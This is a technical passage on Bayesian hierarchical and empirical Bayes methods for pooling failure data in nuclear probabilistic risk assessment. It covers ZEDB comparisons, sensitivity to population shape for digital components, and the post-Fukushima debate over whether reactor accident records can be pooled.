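The Delft group wrote its own program from the published description of ZEDB's method and compared its results with ZEDB's on three data sets. ZEDB also supports a gamma population. The table compares Delft's gamma results under Pörn's hyperprior with ZEDB's gamma results, in failures per million hours.

| | 5th percentile, Delft / ZEDB | Median, Delft / ZEDB | 95th percentile, Delft / ZEDB |
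|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1: 12 plants, 18 failures, 288,000 hours | 28 / 33 | 85 / 70 | 206 / 130 |
| Set 2: 6 plants, 4 failures, 54,000 hours | 39 / 122 | 143 / 172 | 332 / 345 |
| Set 3: 3 plants, 1 failure, 17,000 hours | 37 / 121 | 212 / 258 | 665 / 741 |

For the three plants with one failure in total, Delft's 5th percentile is less than a third of ZEDB's. The gap is nearly as large for set 2. Bunea and colleagues find the agreement better in set 1, which has more plants, hours and failures. The 5th percentiles do agree better there, but the 95th percentiles, which usually matter more for safety, agree worst.

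Swapping one hyperprior for another made much less difference. For set 3, Delft's median was 175 with a flat hyperprior, 212 with Pörn's and 207 with Hora and Iman's. This comparison understates the effect of the choice, because all three used the same limits on α and β, and the hyperpriors differ most in how they weight the populations beyond those limits.

Delft set the upper limit on β at 5,000 hours for all three sets, while ZEDB's upper limits ranged from 91,000 to 350,000 hours. In set 1, where each plant had 24,000 hours, Delft's limit meant that a plant's own record got a weight of at least 83%, compared with 61% at the peak of the likelihood. Delft therefore pooled too little, which probably explains why its range for set 1 is wider.

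The limits cannot easily explain set 2. The plant of interest had a rate of 167 per million hours, and all six plants together had a rate of 74. ZEDB's wider limits should have moved its estimate towards 74, but its median is above 167 and even its 5th percentile is above 74. ZEDB's figures came from a 2001 report by Becker and Hofer, so they may be based on a different formula as well as different limits.

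Results for the lognormal population were closer. For the first set, the likelihood has a clear peak in μ and σ, and Bunea and colleagues argue that any limits that enclose it will give much the same answer. They count this as a significant advantage over the gamma. The advantage is less certain than it appears, because a lognormal with σ near zero also describes identical plants, and the likelihood again levels off above zero there. ZEDB's hyperprior, 1/σ², has infinite area near σ = 0, so the result can depend on the lower limit on σ, as it did on the upper limit on β for the gamma. In set 3 the likelihood showed no visible peak and seemed to concentrate at σ = 0.

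Becker had proposed four ways of applying Jeffreys's rule to the lognormal, each starting from a different pair of parameters. The Delft program gave these medians, again per million hours.

| Parameters | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ and σ (ZEDB's choice) | 61 | 77 | 69 |
| Mean and coefficient of variation | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 55 | 20 | 33 |
| Mean and σ | 58 | 49 | 39 |

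The choice hardly matters with 12 plants, but with six it changes the median by a factor of almost four. Jeffreys designed the full rule to give equivalent priors whichever parameters the analyst starts from, so part of this difference must come from departing from the rule. ZEDB's medians under the first version were close to Delft's, but its 95th percentile for set 2 was about 50% higher.

In the 2005 journal version, Bunea and colleagues report good agreement with ZEDB for various prior distributions. They attribute the remaining differences to numerical choices such as step sizes and truncation bounds. Users of the database could reasonably ask which bounds were used, because for small groups of plants the truncation bounds are part of the model.

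### Simulation in place of integration

By the time of the Delft check, statisticians outside nuclear risk analysis had mostly stopped doing such integrals on a grid and used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead. MCMC draws a long series of random samples, each depending only on the one before. For a gamma population, the program starts from a guess at α and β, draws each plant's rate from Gamma(α + kᵢ, β + Tᵢ), then draws new values of α and β given those rates, and repeats. The analyst discards the early draws. The rest follow the posterior distribution, so their averages and percentiles estimate those of the posterior. To check that the draws have settled into that distribution, the analyst runs two or more chains from different starting points and compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Kelly and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*,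 a training course for the NRC, give the usual rule of thumb that the ratio from this comparison should be below 1.2.

The free program BUGS and its successor WinBUGS made full hierarchical Bayes routine. The review *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* says that Siu and Kelly's 1998 tutorial concentrated on Kaplan's procedure and empirical Bayes because software and computers were limited at the time. A decade later, an analyst could specify a full hierarchical model in about ten lines of code.

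Kelly and Atwood tried full hierarchical Bayes in 2008 on the offsite-power records from 23 sources. They gave α and β independent gamma hyperpriors with both parameters equal to 0.0001, which are proper but extremely diffuse. The two chains had not mixed after 100,000 draws, and their estimates still differed significantly after more than a million.

They traced the failure to a correlation of 0.98 between α and β. The data determine the mean α/β fairly well, so a change in α is plausible only if β changes in proportion. A sampler that updates one parameter at a time can therefore move only in tiny steps. The Delft group had plotted this same ridge. The hyperprior makes the problem worse because its weight along the ridge falls off only about as fast as Pörn's until β reaches the thousands.

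Kelly and Atwood then rewrote the gamma distribution in terms of its mean and coefficient of variation, which are nearly independent, and gave each a diffuse gamma hyperprior. The chains now converged within a couple of thousand draws. They discarded the first 10,000 draws and kept the next 100,000. The resulting predictive distribution matched the empirical Bayes fit, with a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.20 events a year.

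The new version also changed the hyperprior, because independent distributions for the mean and coefficient of variation are not equivalent to independent distributions for α and β. The posterior for the coefficient of variation was concentrated at small values, which Kelly and Atwood took as a sign of little variation between sources. The hyperprior may have contributed to this. A gamma distribution with both parameters at 0.0001 has 99.9% of its weight below 0.01, so if they used those values again, their hyperprior heavily favored identical sources. But the posterior for σ was also concentrated near zero when they switched to a lognormal population with a uniform hyperprior on σ from 0 to 5, so the records must be part of the reason. The 90% interval with that population was 0.02 to 0.24.

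### When the two approaches part

The match with empirical Bayes is a little surprising, since the standard errors of α̂ and β̂ for these data are nearly as large as the estimates. One likely reason is that the comparison used the predictive distribution for a new source. Hierarchical Bayes averages over populations both narrower and wider than the best-fitting one, and their effects on a 90% interval can largely cancel. Kelly and Atwood warn that the two methods do not always agree this closely and that hierarchical intervals tend to be wider.

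The two methods differ most when the data provide little information about the spread. In ZEDB's second data set, the counts vary no more than chance would predict, so maximum likelihood gives a single rate of 74 per million hours for all six plants. A hierarchical analysis with a sensible hyperprior keeps some variation between plants, because four failures are too few to rule it out. The resulting wider interval better reflects uncertainty about the population, but its width depends on the hyperprior and is therefore partly a matter of judgment. Gribok and colleagues note that empirical Bayes approximates hierarchical Bayes when both assume the same family of distributions for the population, but can otherwise give significantly different results.

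In their course, Kelly and Smith treat hierarchical Bayes as the main method, and empirical Bayes as an older approximation to it and a convenient source of starting values for the simulation. They say that hierarchical Bayes can converge slowly, especially when plants vary little, and that some results are sensitive to the family of distributions chosen for the population when plants vary a lot. By 2018 Gribok and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory were calling hierarchical Bayes the method of choice in Bayesian statistics, although most of the methods they tested on plant records were empirical Bayes.

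For a lognormal population, Kelly and Atwood recommend a uniform hyperprior on σ with finite bounds, wide enough that the posterior does not run into the upper one. They suggest 0 to 5, since a σ of 1.4 already means a factor of 100 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. They found that another team's data-based bounds for digital equipment had cut off the upper tail of σ, so they say analysts should not choose the bounds by looking at the data. A uniform density on σ also avoids the infinite area near zero that a 1/σ² density has.

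Kelly and Smith set their students a problem in which the choice of pooling and hyperpriors can affect a decision. The records cover 195 emergency diesel generators, and the aim is to show with 95% confidence that each one starts at least 95% of the time. Seven generators have observed failure rates above 5%. When the generators are analysed separately, quite a few miss the target, many of them probably because their records are short. With complete pooling they all pass by a wide margin, including any that are truly unreliable. The students fit a hierarchical model with a beta population distribution and diffuse hyperpriors to find which generators fail. They then repeat the analysis with α uniform from 0 to 10 and β uniform from 0 to 100, and see whether the list changes. Those bounds give the population distribution no more weight than 110 demands, which limits how much the other generators'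 records can improve the estimate for an unreliable one.

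## How the assumed population shape sets the mean and the tail, from 2006

Kelly and Atwood's offsite-power sources differed so little that the choice between a gamma and a lognormal population hardly mattered. The choice matters far more when failure rates vary by orders of magnitude, as they do in records of digital control equipment. In those records, changing the population shape and the hyperprior multiplied the estimated mean failure rate by 12 but barely changed the median.

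### Digital components with thousandfold differences

In the 2000s, American plants were replacing analog control systems with digital ones but had few failure records for the new parts. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory found only 18 failures of digital control components in the NRC's reliability data from 2000 onwards. So two of its members, Yue and Chu, pooled records from other industries in *Estimation of Failure Rates of Digital Components Using a Hierarchical Bayesian Method* (2006).

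The team's later report, the NRC's *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008), lists 35 records for one type of component, which appear to be the same data. The records contain 766 failures in 51.5 billion hours. Twenty-one records have no failures, and the observed rate in the other 14 ranges from 0.0012 to 1.42 per million hours. A chi-square test of a single common rate gave a statistic of 14,481, where chance alone would give about 34.

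Kelly and Atwood reanalysed Yue and Chu's data with three versions of the hierarchical model. The table gives the predictive distribution for a new unit, in failures per million hours.

| Population | Hyperprior | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Diffuse | 0.00000007 | 0.011 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Lognormal | Set from the data, σ from 1 to 3.5 | 0.00009 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
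| Lognormal | Wide, σ from 0 to 5 | 0.00006 | 0.007 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The median and the 95th percentile depend little on the model, but the 5th percentile differs about a thousandfold between the gamma and the lognormal. With the wide hyperprior, the mean is twice the 95th percentile, so more than 95% of components would have a below-average failure rate.

The Brookhaven team saw the same split when it tried eight combinations of population shape and hyperprior. According to the NRC report, the five lognormal versions gave means of 0.30 to 0.34, and the three gamma versions gave 0.09 to 0.15.

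### Why the gamma mean is low and the lognormal mean high

A gamma distribution's coefficient of variation is 1/√α, so it can represent very different rates only if α is well below 1. Here the posterior mean of α was 0.24. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, and for low rates the share of units with rates below λ is proportional to λ^α. With α = 0.24, λ must fall by a factor of about 15,000 for that share to fall by a factor of ten. At high rates the density falls exponentially, so the gamma can match the wide spread in the data only by putting a great deal of probability near zero. Its 5th percentile corresponds to one failure in 1.7 billion years, although all 35 records together cover only about 6 million component-years.

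The Brookhaven team suspected that the gamma results came from the ridge in the gamma likelihood. That seems unlikely, because the ridge consists of populations of nearly identical units, which these data almost rule out. Kelly and Atwood attribute the results to the probability the gamma puts near zero, which they say makes the mean and the lower percentiles too low. They are surely right about the lower percentiles. Their case is weaker for the mean, because the plain average of the 35 observed rates is 0.075, slightly below the gamma's 0.09. But more than half of that average comes from one record with two failures in 1.4 million hours, so the data are weak evidence about the mean either way.

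A lognormal's mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), whereas its median, e^μ, does not depend on σ. The table holds the median at 0.007 failures per million hours and varies σ.

| σ | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 21 | 1,900 |

The 5th and 95th percentiles that Kelly and Atwood report correspond to a σ of about 2.8. But the posterior covers a range of σ values, and the largest ones dominate the mean. A 1 in 2,000 probability that σ is near 5 would add almost 1 to the mean.

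Yue and Chu treated 0.001 and 2, roughly the lowest and highest observed rates, as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal, which gave a σ of 2.3. Their hyperprior then let σ vary only between 1 and 3.5, which cut off its upper tail. Moving the upper bound to 5 raised the mean from 0.29 to 1.1. Kelly and Atwood consider 0.29 too small, but they also call 1.1 unrepresentative.

### A mean that depends on the cut-off

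Raising the limit beyond 5 would increase the mean again, and no limit is high enough to stop the increase. The reason is easiest to see when the analyst knows n plants' rates exactly. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) gives the posterior for a lognormal's σ² under constant priors, an inverse chi-squared distribution whose density falls only as a power of σ² when σ² is large. With a hyperprior flat in μ and σ, the corresponding result is

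p(σ | data) ∝ σ^−(n−1) exp(−D/2σ²)

where D is the sum of squared deviations of the log rates from their average, m. The mean for a new plant, averaged over μ as well, is

e^m ∫ exp[(1 + 1/n)σ²/2] p(σ | data) dσ

The exponential in σ² eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite for every n. More plants make large values of σ less probable, but the mean still diverges.

Suppose ten invented plants have records long enough to establish their pump failure rates as 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 a year. The table gives the mean failure rate for an eleventh plant, assuming the population of rates is lognormal.

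| Upper limit on σ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures a year | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 2.0 | 104 |

Raising the upper limit on σ from 4 to 6 multiplies the mean by 300, even though the posterior probability that σ exceeds 4 is only one in 3,000. The ten records provide no basis for choosing between these two limits. The 95th percentile, by contrast, stays near 0.6 failures a year for any limit of 3 or more.

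Simulation can hide this problem, because any finite set of random draws has a finite average. In one of the Brookhaven team's lognormal versions, σ had no upper limit. The simulated mean was 0.49 after 10,000 draws, 0.22 after 100,000 and 0.40 after a million, while the other results hardly changed. This version has no finite mean, so the simulated mean cannot converge to one. The NRC report treats it as converged because it was 0.336 after 3 million draws and 0.338 after more than 4 million, but those values agree only because the later draws happened to include no very large σ. Of the team's five lognormal versions, only the one that kept σ below 3.5 has a finite mean.

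Statisticians outside nuclear risk analysis have since worked out when the mean exists. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2012), in *Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss*, point out that many popular priors for the variance lead to infinite posterior moments. Gardini, Trivisano and Fabrizi (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis of ANOVA and Mixed Models on the Log-Transformed Response Variable*, extend the result to hierarchical models. For the mean to exist, an untruncated prior has to contain a factor that falls exponentially in σ². Uniform, half-Cauchy, inverse-gamma and lognormal priors lack this factor, so the analyst has to truncate them.

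Gardini and colleagues propose a generalized inverse Gaussian prior, which contains the factor exp(−γ²σ²/2). With m groups, the mean is finite only if γ² exceeds 1 + 1/m, the value at which this factor exactly offsets the exponential in the integral above. They advise setting γ somewhat higher, because an integral that is barely finite is still numerically unstable. This prior avoids the need for a sharp cut-off, but γ still helps determine the mean, so in a small fleet choosing it remains partly a judgment about how widely plants could differ.

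### Why a risk assessment needs the mean

A PRA needs the mean, even when it is this fragile, because a PRA adds up the frequencies of many accident scenarios and only means add up correctly. The median, which Kelly and Atwood suggest reporting for very variable data, can't replace it in that sum. If one component's mean rate is twelve times as high, every scenario that depends on that component alone becomes twelve times as frequent. The headline result is usually a mean too. Siu and colleagues, for example, discuss American plants in terms of mean core damage frequency.

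Redundant equipment increases the sensitivity to the assumed shape. When two components of the same type share one unknown failure rate λ, the chance that both fail depends on the mean of λ², not the square of the mean. For a lognormal, the mean of λ² is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean, so an analyst who multiplies the two means together would miss a factor of 2.7 when σ is 1 and 55 when σ is 2.

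### Rates above the highest one observed

When failure rates vary moderately between plants, the mean can be stable while the tail remains uncertain. The best-fitting gamma for the ten invented plants is about Gamma(1.29, 12.8), with a mean of 0.101 failures a year. The best-fitting lognormal has a median of 0.065, a σ of 1.01 and a mean of 0.109. The ten rates are only 1.1 times as probable under the gamma as under the lognormal, so the data do not favour either shape. The table gives the chance that an eleventh plant's failure rate exceeds a limit.

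| Limit, failures a year | Observed plants above it | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 of 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1 of 10 | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | None | 0.33% | 2.2% |
| 1 | None | 0.0007% | 0.34% |

The two populations roughly agree within the range of observed rates, but their probabilities of exceeding a limit of 1 failure a year, about three times the highest observed rate, differ by a factor of 500. The figures in both columns are calculated as if the fitted parameters were known. Averaging over μ and σ with the flat hyperprior raises the lognormal's probability of exceeding the limit from 0.34% to 2.5%.

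Data from more plants would only slowly help distinguish a lognormal population from a gamma. If the population were lognormal with σ = 1, it would take about 40 plants with exactly known rates before the lognormal typically fitted 20 times better than the gamma. Real plants have only a few failures each, so their rates are uncertain and the two shapes are even harder to tell apart.

Without an assumed shape, the records put only a weak bound on the share of plants whose failure rates exceed a given limit. Replacing a share ε of any population that fits the ten plants with plants above the limit multiplies the probability of the data by at least (1 − ε)^10. When ε is 5%, that factor is 0.60, which is almost no evidence against the altered population. It falls to one in 20 only when ε reaches 26%, or 8% with 35 plants. Any claim that a smaller share of plants exceeds the limit has to rest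 on the assumed shape or on knowledge from outside the records.

### Percentiles, several shapes and physical limits

It makes sense to report percentiles inside the range of the data alongside the mean. In Kelly and Atwood's comparison, the 95th percentile rose by only 28% while the mean rose twelvefold. The percentiles need some care to calculate, though. According to the MaRDI portal's *BayesLN* page, which describes software for lognormal data, even the quantiles have no finite posterior moments under common priors. An analyst who computes the population's 95th percentile for every simulated μ and σ and then averages the results is again averaging a quantity with an infinite mean. Taking the 95th percentile of the predictive distribution avoids the problem.

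Fitting several shapes shows how much an answer depends on the shape, though the range of results varies with the shapes the analyst tries. For the ten plants, Gaver's heavy-tailed log-Student-t with four degrees of freedom has the same quartiles as the lognormal but gives a 2% chance of a rate above 1 a year, six times the lognormal's. The log-Student-t's mean is infinite even when the analyst knows all its parameters.

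Averaging over shapes, with weights that depend on fit, gives one answer but does not settle the disagreement between them. With weights of 53% on the gamma and 47% on the lognormal, the chance of a rate above 1 a year is 0.16%, close to half the lognormal figure, because the gamma contributes almost nothing. An averaged tail probability is mostly the probability from the heaviest-tailed shape multiplied by that shape's weight. The averaged distribution has an infinite mean if any of the shapes does.

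A physical limit on the failure rate works much better for the mean than a limit on σ. An analyst can defend some upper limit without looking at the data, because no plant would keep a pump that broke down every day. These are the results for the ten plants with no limit on σ and any failure rate above the physical limit set equal to it.

| Highest possible rate, failures a year | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
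|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures a year | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

A thousandfold change in the limit less than doubles the mean, so the analyst needs only a rough limit. The chance of exceeding a threshold below the limit still depends on the population's shape. For failures on demand, the natural limit is a probability of 1, which a lognormal population can exceed but a beta population cannot.

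Analysts still tend to choose the shape by convention. An update from INL, the Idaho laboratory, based on data from 2006 to 2020, supplies the NRC's plant models with gamma distributions for failure rates and beta distributions for failures on demand. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) uses a lognormal in its numerical examples to describe how error probabilities vary between control-room crews and tasks. The paper also describes an established method, SPAR-H, which uses a beta partly because a beta can mimic a lognormal. The two may match over most of the distribution, but the ten-plant example shows that such a match guarantees little about the tail.

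It can be more useful to ask why the rates differ so much. The Brookhaven team combined records from different quality grades and operating environments to include as much data as possible. In the 35 printed records, commercial-grade components failed 251 times in 49.1 billion hours, or 0.005 times per million hours. Components of unknown quality failed 514 times in 2.2 billion hours, or 0.23 times per million hours, about 45 times the commercial-grade rate. Among the commercial-grade records that contain failures, the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest, compared with more than 1,000 times in the full set. A population model for commercial-grade parts alone would have a much smaller σ, and its mean would be far less sensitive to the assumed shape.

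"Unknown" means only that the record doesn't give the component's grade. Some of those parts may have been commercial-grade too, and leaving them out would then remove some of the worst commercial records. The database also did not define a failure, so differences in what each source counted as one could explain part of the gap. Partly for this reason, the NRC report warns against using its pooled distributions to support decisions. Across 30 types of digital component, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th ranged from about 20 for latches to more than 100,000 for processing units. Eighteen years later, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) still lists robust reliability estimates for digital components as a challenge, and recommends that the agency consider adding their failures to its regular data collection.

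## Whether past and present reactors can be pooled: the debate after Fukushima

The digital components were hard to pool because they came from different quality grades and environments. Reactors raise a further difficulty because their owners and regulators change them after accidents. This became a public dispute after March 2011, when a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. Several researchers then estimated the core damage frequency by dividing the world's accidents by its reactor-years, and got far higher figures than PRAs had. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) convert such rates into the average time between major accidents for a fleet of 400 reactors. It is 25 years at a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, typical of estimates from past events, and 2,500 years at one in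 a million, typical of PRAs.

### Three Mile Island and the reactors that came after it

George Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, argued against simply dividing the number of events by reactor-years while he was a commissioner of the NRC. American light-water reactors had one core damage event in 3,839 reactor-years, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which gives a rate of 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 7.8. PRAs for 61 American units gave a mean of 0.47 per 10,000, less than a fifth of that rate.

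One accident is weak evidence of a conflict, because even if every American reactor had always had a rate of 0.47 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years would have been about one in six. Apostolakis's more basic objection is that dividing one accident by all those reactor-years treats Three Mile Island as exchangeable with today's reactors, which are different because of that accident. The NRC tightened its requirements for backup feedwater and pressure relief valves and overhauled operator training, and the industry set up an institute to oversee its own performance. After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to prepare for external events beyond those they were designed for.

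Apostolakis asks his audience to imagine an astronaut about to fly a mission that has been flown five times before. In one scenario, the first four flights succeeded and the fifth failed. In another, the first failed and the next four succeeded. If the flights are exchangeable, their order is irrelevant and the risk must be the same in both scenarios. With a uniform prior, the beta posterior gives a 2/7 chance that the next flight fails in either case. Most astronauts would surely prefer the scenario with the early failure, since engineers have probably fixed the cause and four flights have tested the repair.

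Apostolakis's other example is the American presidency. Four assassinations in 211 years give a yearly death rate of 0.019, which is 48 times a firefighter's. He argues that this rate does not describe a modern president's risk, because three of the four assassinations happened before 1902.

A failure in such a group is evidence about the past failure rate, and it also lowers the future rate. Under exchangeability, an accident at one plant can only raise the estimated rate for the others or leave it unchanged, but their true rate may fall if they are redesigned in response. Such redesign violates assumption CI.1 of the two-stage method, because a later plant's failure rate then depends on earlier plants' failure counts even when the population distribution is known. The same problem arises for any units whose makers repair them after failures elsewhere, including AI models that developers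 retrain after a published failure.

### Raju's test of the vendors' figures

The physicist Suvrat Raju (2014) argued the opposite in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. He considered it impossible to find the true accident rate from so few accidents, so he asked how probable it was that the rate was as low as reactor vendors claimed. Westinghouse gave a core damage frequency of 0.51 per million reactor-years for its AP1000, Areva gave 0.71 for its EPR, and Indian officials gave 0.1 for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

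By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counted eight in which a significant amount of fuel had melted. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany; the others were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. With a flat prior, the posterior for a constant rate λ is Gamma(9, 15,247), and for a very small claimed rate λ₀

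P(λ ≤ λ₀) ≈ (15,247 λ₀)⁹ / 9!

For the AP1000 this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Raju prefers to count three, since all three reactors contribute to the operating time. Counting three is reasonable for an average rate, but one tsunami hit all three reactors, so treating the accidents as independent overstates the evidence.

Raju anticipated the objection that reactors have improved. He let the accident rate fall exponentially, by a factor of up to 50, as the industry gained experience. The probability that the AP1000 figure was right was still only about 10⁻¹², even with Fukushima counted as a single accident.

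To allow for differences between regions, he took the posterior for the rest of the world, scaled it by how safe a region is thought to be, and used the result as that region's prior. If French reactors are assumed to be twice as safe as others, the probability that Areva's figure for large radioactive releases is right is about 10⁻¹⁹. The method resembles Kaplan's second stage, but its prior includes only uncertainty about the average for the rest of the world. Because it has no population variability distribution, it is complete pooling with an assumed correction for regional safety.

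Apostolakis tested the American PRA mean, whereas Raju tested the vendors' figures, which are roughly a hundredth of that mean and belong to new designs that contributed almost nothing to the record. Raju's constant-rate method also rejects the American mean as a worldwide rate, with a probability of about one in 100,000 if Fukushima is counted once. But the NRC's claim covers only current American plants, not Soviet reactors or those of the 1960s.

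### Causes that a PRA can miss

The accident record includes every cause of accidents so far, whether or not an analyst had thought of it. Raju points out that Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion.

He also cites Boeing's estimate that the batteries on its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000. He then asks why reactor suppliers refuse liability for accidents in India if they believe their own figures. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring a reactor up to the legal cap would cost about 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal is at least awkward for the suppliers, though they may have had other reasons for it, such as doubt that the cap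 would hold.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric*, give a mathematical version of the generator argument. A reactor's core is damaged when an initiating event arrives while its protections are down. The long-run frequency is therefore the average of a product:

average of (event rate × unavailability) = average event rate × average unavailability + covariance

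Wortman and colleagues argue that PRAs leave out the covariance between initiating events and protection failures. Suppose severe storms occupy 1% of the time (all numbers invented). During storms, initiating events arrive at a rate of 1 a year instead of 0.1, and the protections are down 2% of the time instead of 0.1%. Multiplying the average event rate by the average fraction of time the protections are down gives 1.3 core damage events per 10,000 years, while the correct figure is 3.0.

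A PRA that analyses storms as a separate scenario handles this example correctly, and modern PRAs treat earthquakes, floods and high winds separately. The bias comes from dependencies nobody has identified, and Wortman and colleagues argue that plant records contain far too little data to reveal them. They also argue that if engineers keep finding and removing ways to fail, the protections never reach a steady state. There may then be no constant long-run frequency to estimate, which would weaken both sides' arguments.

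Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

### The regulator's answer

Apostolakis started a project at the NRC to answer such criticisms, and Siu and colleagues published the result in 2016. They address whether PRA estimates are "better" than global statistics by arguing that PRA estimates are well suited to regulatory decisions, because these estimates reflect what is known about a plant's current design, operation and regulation. They call the exchangeability assumption behind global statistics flawed. Published global statistics ranged from 1 to 20 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, depending on which reactors and accidents the researchers included. The highest came from dividing the three Fukushima accidents by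 the 1,900 reactor-years of boiling water reactors with similar containments.

Siu and colleagues concede that global statistics are "not entirely devoid of value", since analysts should re-examine their models when the models' estimates differ greatly from those statistics. They also acknowledge that the uncertainty ranges in PRAs typically leave out uncertainty about the models and scenarios outside the PRAs' scope, such as some involving aging.

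This is a good reason for a regulator to use a model of the plant when deciding whether it needs another generator, because an industry-wide ratio cannot show what the generator would change. It is a weaker reason to think the model's estimate is closer to the truth, since a model can reflect everything known about a plant and still give too low a total.

The dispute also reached the courts. Massachusetts opposed a new license for the Pilgrim plant, arguing, among other things, that Fukushima showed core-melt accidents are more frequent than the plant's environmental analysis assumed (Lynch 2013, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The NRC refused to reopen the record, and the appeals court upheld the refusal. The court reviewed whether the agency had acted reasonably, so its ruling does not settle which frequency is right.

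### How much safer after each accident?

Both sides accept that reactors have improved, so the useful question is by how much. Wheatley and colleagues count about 4,300 American reactor-years, 3,440 of them from 1980 onwards. Suppose the accident rate fell by a factor r after Three Mile Island. The 860 earlier reactor-years then count as 860r at the present rate, and the best estimate of that rate is

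1 / (860r + 3,440)

With no improvement (r = 1), the estimate is 2.3 per 10,000 reactor-years. With a tenfold improvement it is 0.83, and with a 21-fold improvement it matches the PRA mean of 0.47. The record of one accident followed by decades without another is about four times as probable under a 21-fold improvement as under none, and nearly five times as probable under a hundredfold improvement. No improvement, however large, makes it more than five times as probable, so the record is compatible with almost any amount of learning.

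The worldwide record has more accidents. The next table uses Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (counted once) and divides the accident rate by r after each. Raju lists the reactor-years accumulated at each accident but dates the first two about two years too early. Adjusting for this puts Three Mile Island at roughly 1,830 reactor-years and Chernobyl at roughly 3,900. Fukushima came at 14,572. The last column gives the probability of the record for each r, relative to its probability at the best-fitting r, about 2.5.

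| Improvement after each accident | Present rate per million reactor-years | Relative probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 0.38 |
| 2 times | 67 | 0.94 |
| 3 times | 30 | 0.95 |
| 5 times | 9 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 14 times | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Raising the assumed improvement from none to tenfold changes the estimated present accident rate by a factor of 140, but it changes the probability of the observed accident record by less than a factor of three. Adding the smaller accidents at Saint-Laurent and Greifswald narrows the range of improvement factors that fit the record. The best factor is then 1.7, and values from 1.1 to 2.6 fit tolerably well, but the estimated present rate still varies 20-fold across that range.

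The last row reaches the AP1000 figure, but only with a total improvement of nearly 3,000-fold. That is very hard to believe, but the timing of three accidents does not rule it out. Raju's extremely small probabilities therefore depend heavily on his cap of 50 on total improvement, which is a sensible judgment but did not come from the accident record.

Other ways of letting the rate change give equally scattered answers. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) compared several models of the same record in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*. According to their slides, a constant rate gave 6.7 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years after Fukushima. A steady time trend gave 0.32, and a drifting rate that weights recent years more heavily gave about 20. Fukushima raised the constant-rate estimate by 8% and the drifting-rate estimate 44-fold. In the drifting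 model, a recent accident is a sign that reactors have become more dangerous, whereas the improvement model assumes they are about to become safer.

### Evidence from lesser events

Smaller failures are more common, so they should give a better measure of learning. Wheatley and colleagues used precursors, events that would have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. They added up the estimated probabilities that each precursor would have led to core damage and divided by reactor-years. For American plants since 1980, this gives 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, close to the PRA mean. They describe a hundredfold fall after Three Mile Island, but the averages in their table, which include that accident, imply a fall of about 36-fold.

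They defend pooling for this purpose because most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar hazards. The agreement with PRA is less reassuring than it looks, because the probabilities assigned to the American precursors come from PRA models. If those models omit a way for an event to get worse, the probability assigned to the precursor will also be too low.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, found much less learning. In one list of accidents of all sizes, the yearly rate per reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a factor of 2.5, while total operating experience grew more than 150-fold. A second, shorter list showed no significant fall. Both lists are incomplete, and better reporting over time could hide an improvement. Minor accidents may also be a poor guide to core damage, since a regulator focused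 on meltdowns could make them much rarer without preventing many small leaks.

### Why pumps are easier to pool

Siu and colleagues reject exchangeability for whole plants but consider it approximately valid for components. They cite NRC studies in which failure rates from operating experience were generally consistent with the values used in PRAs. No comparable check is possible for core damage.

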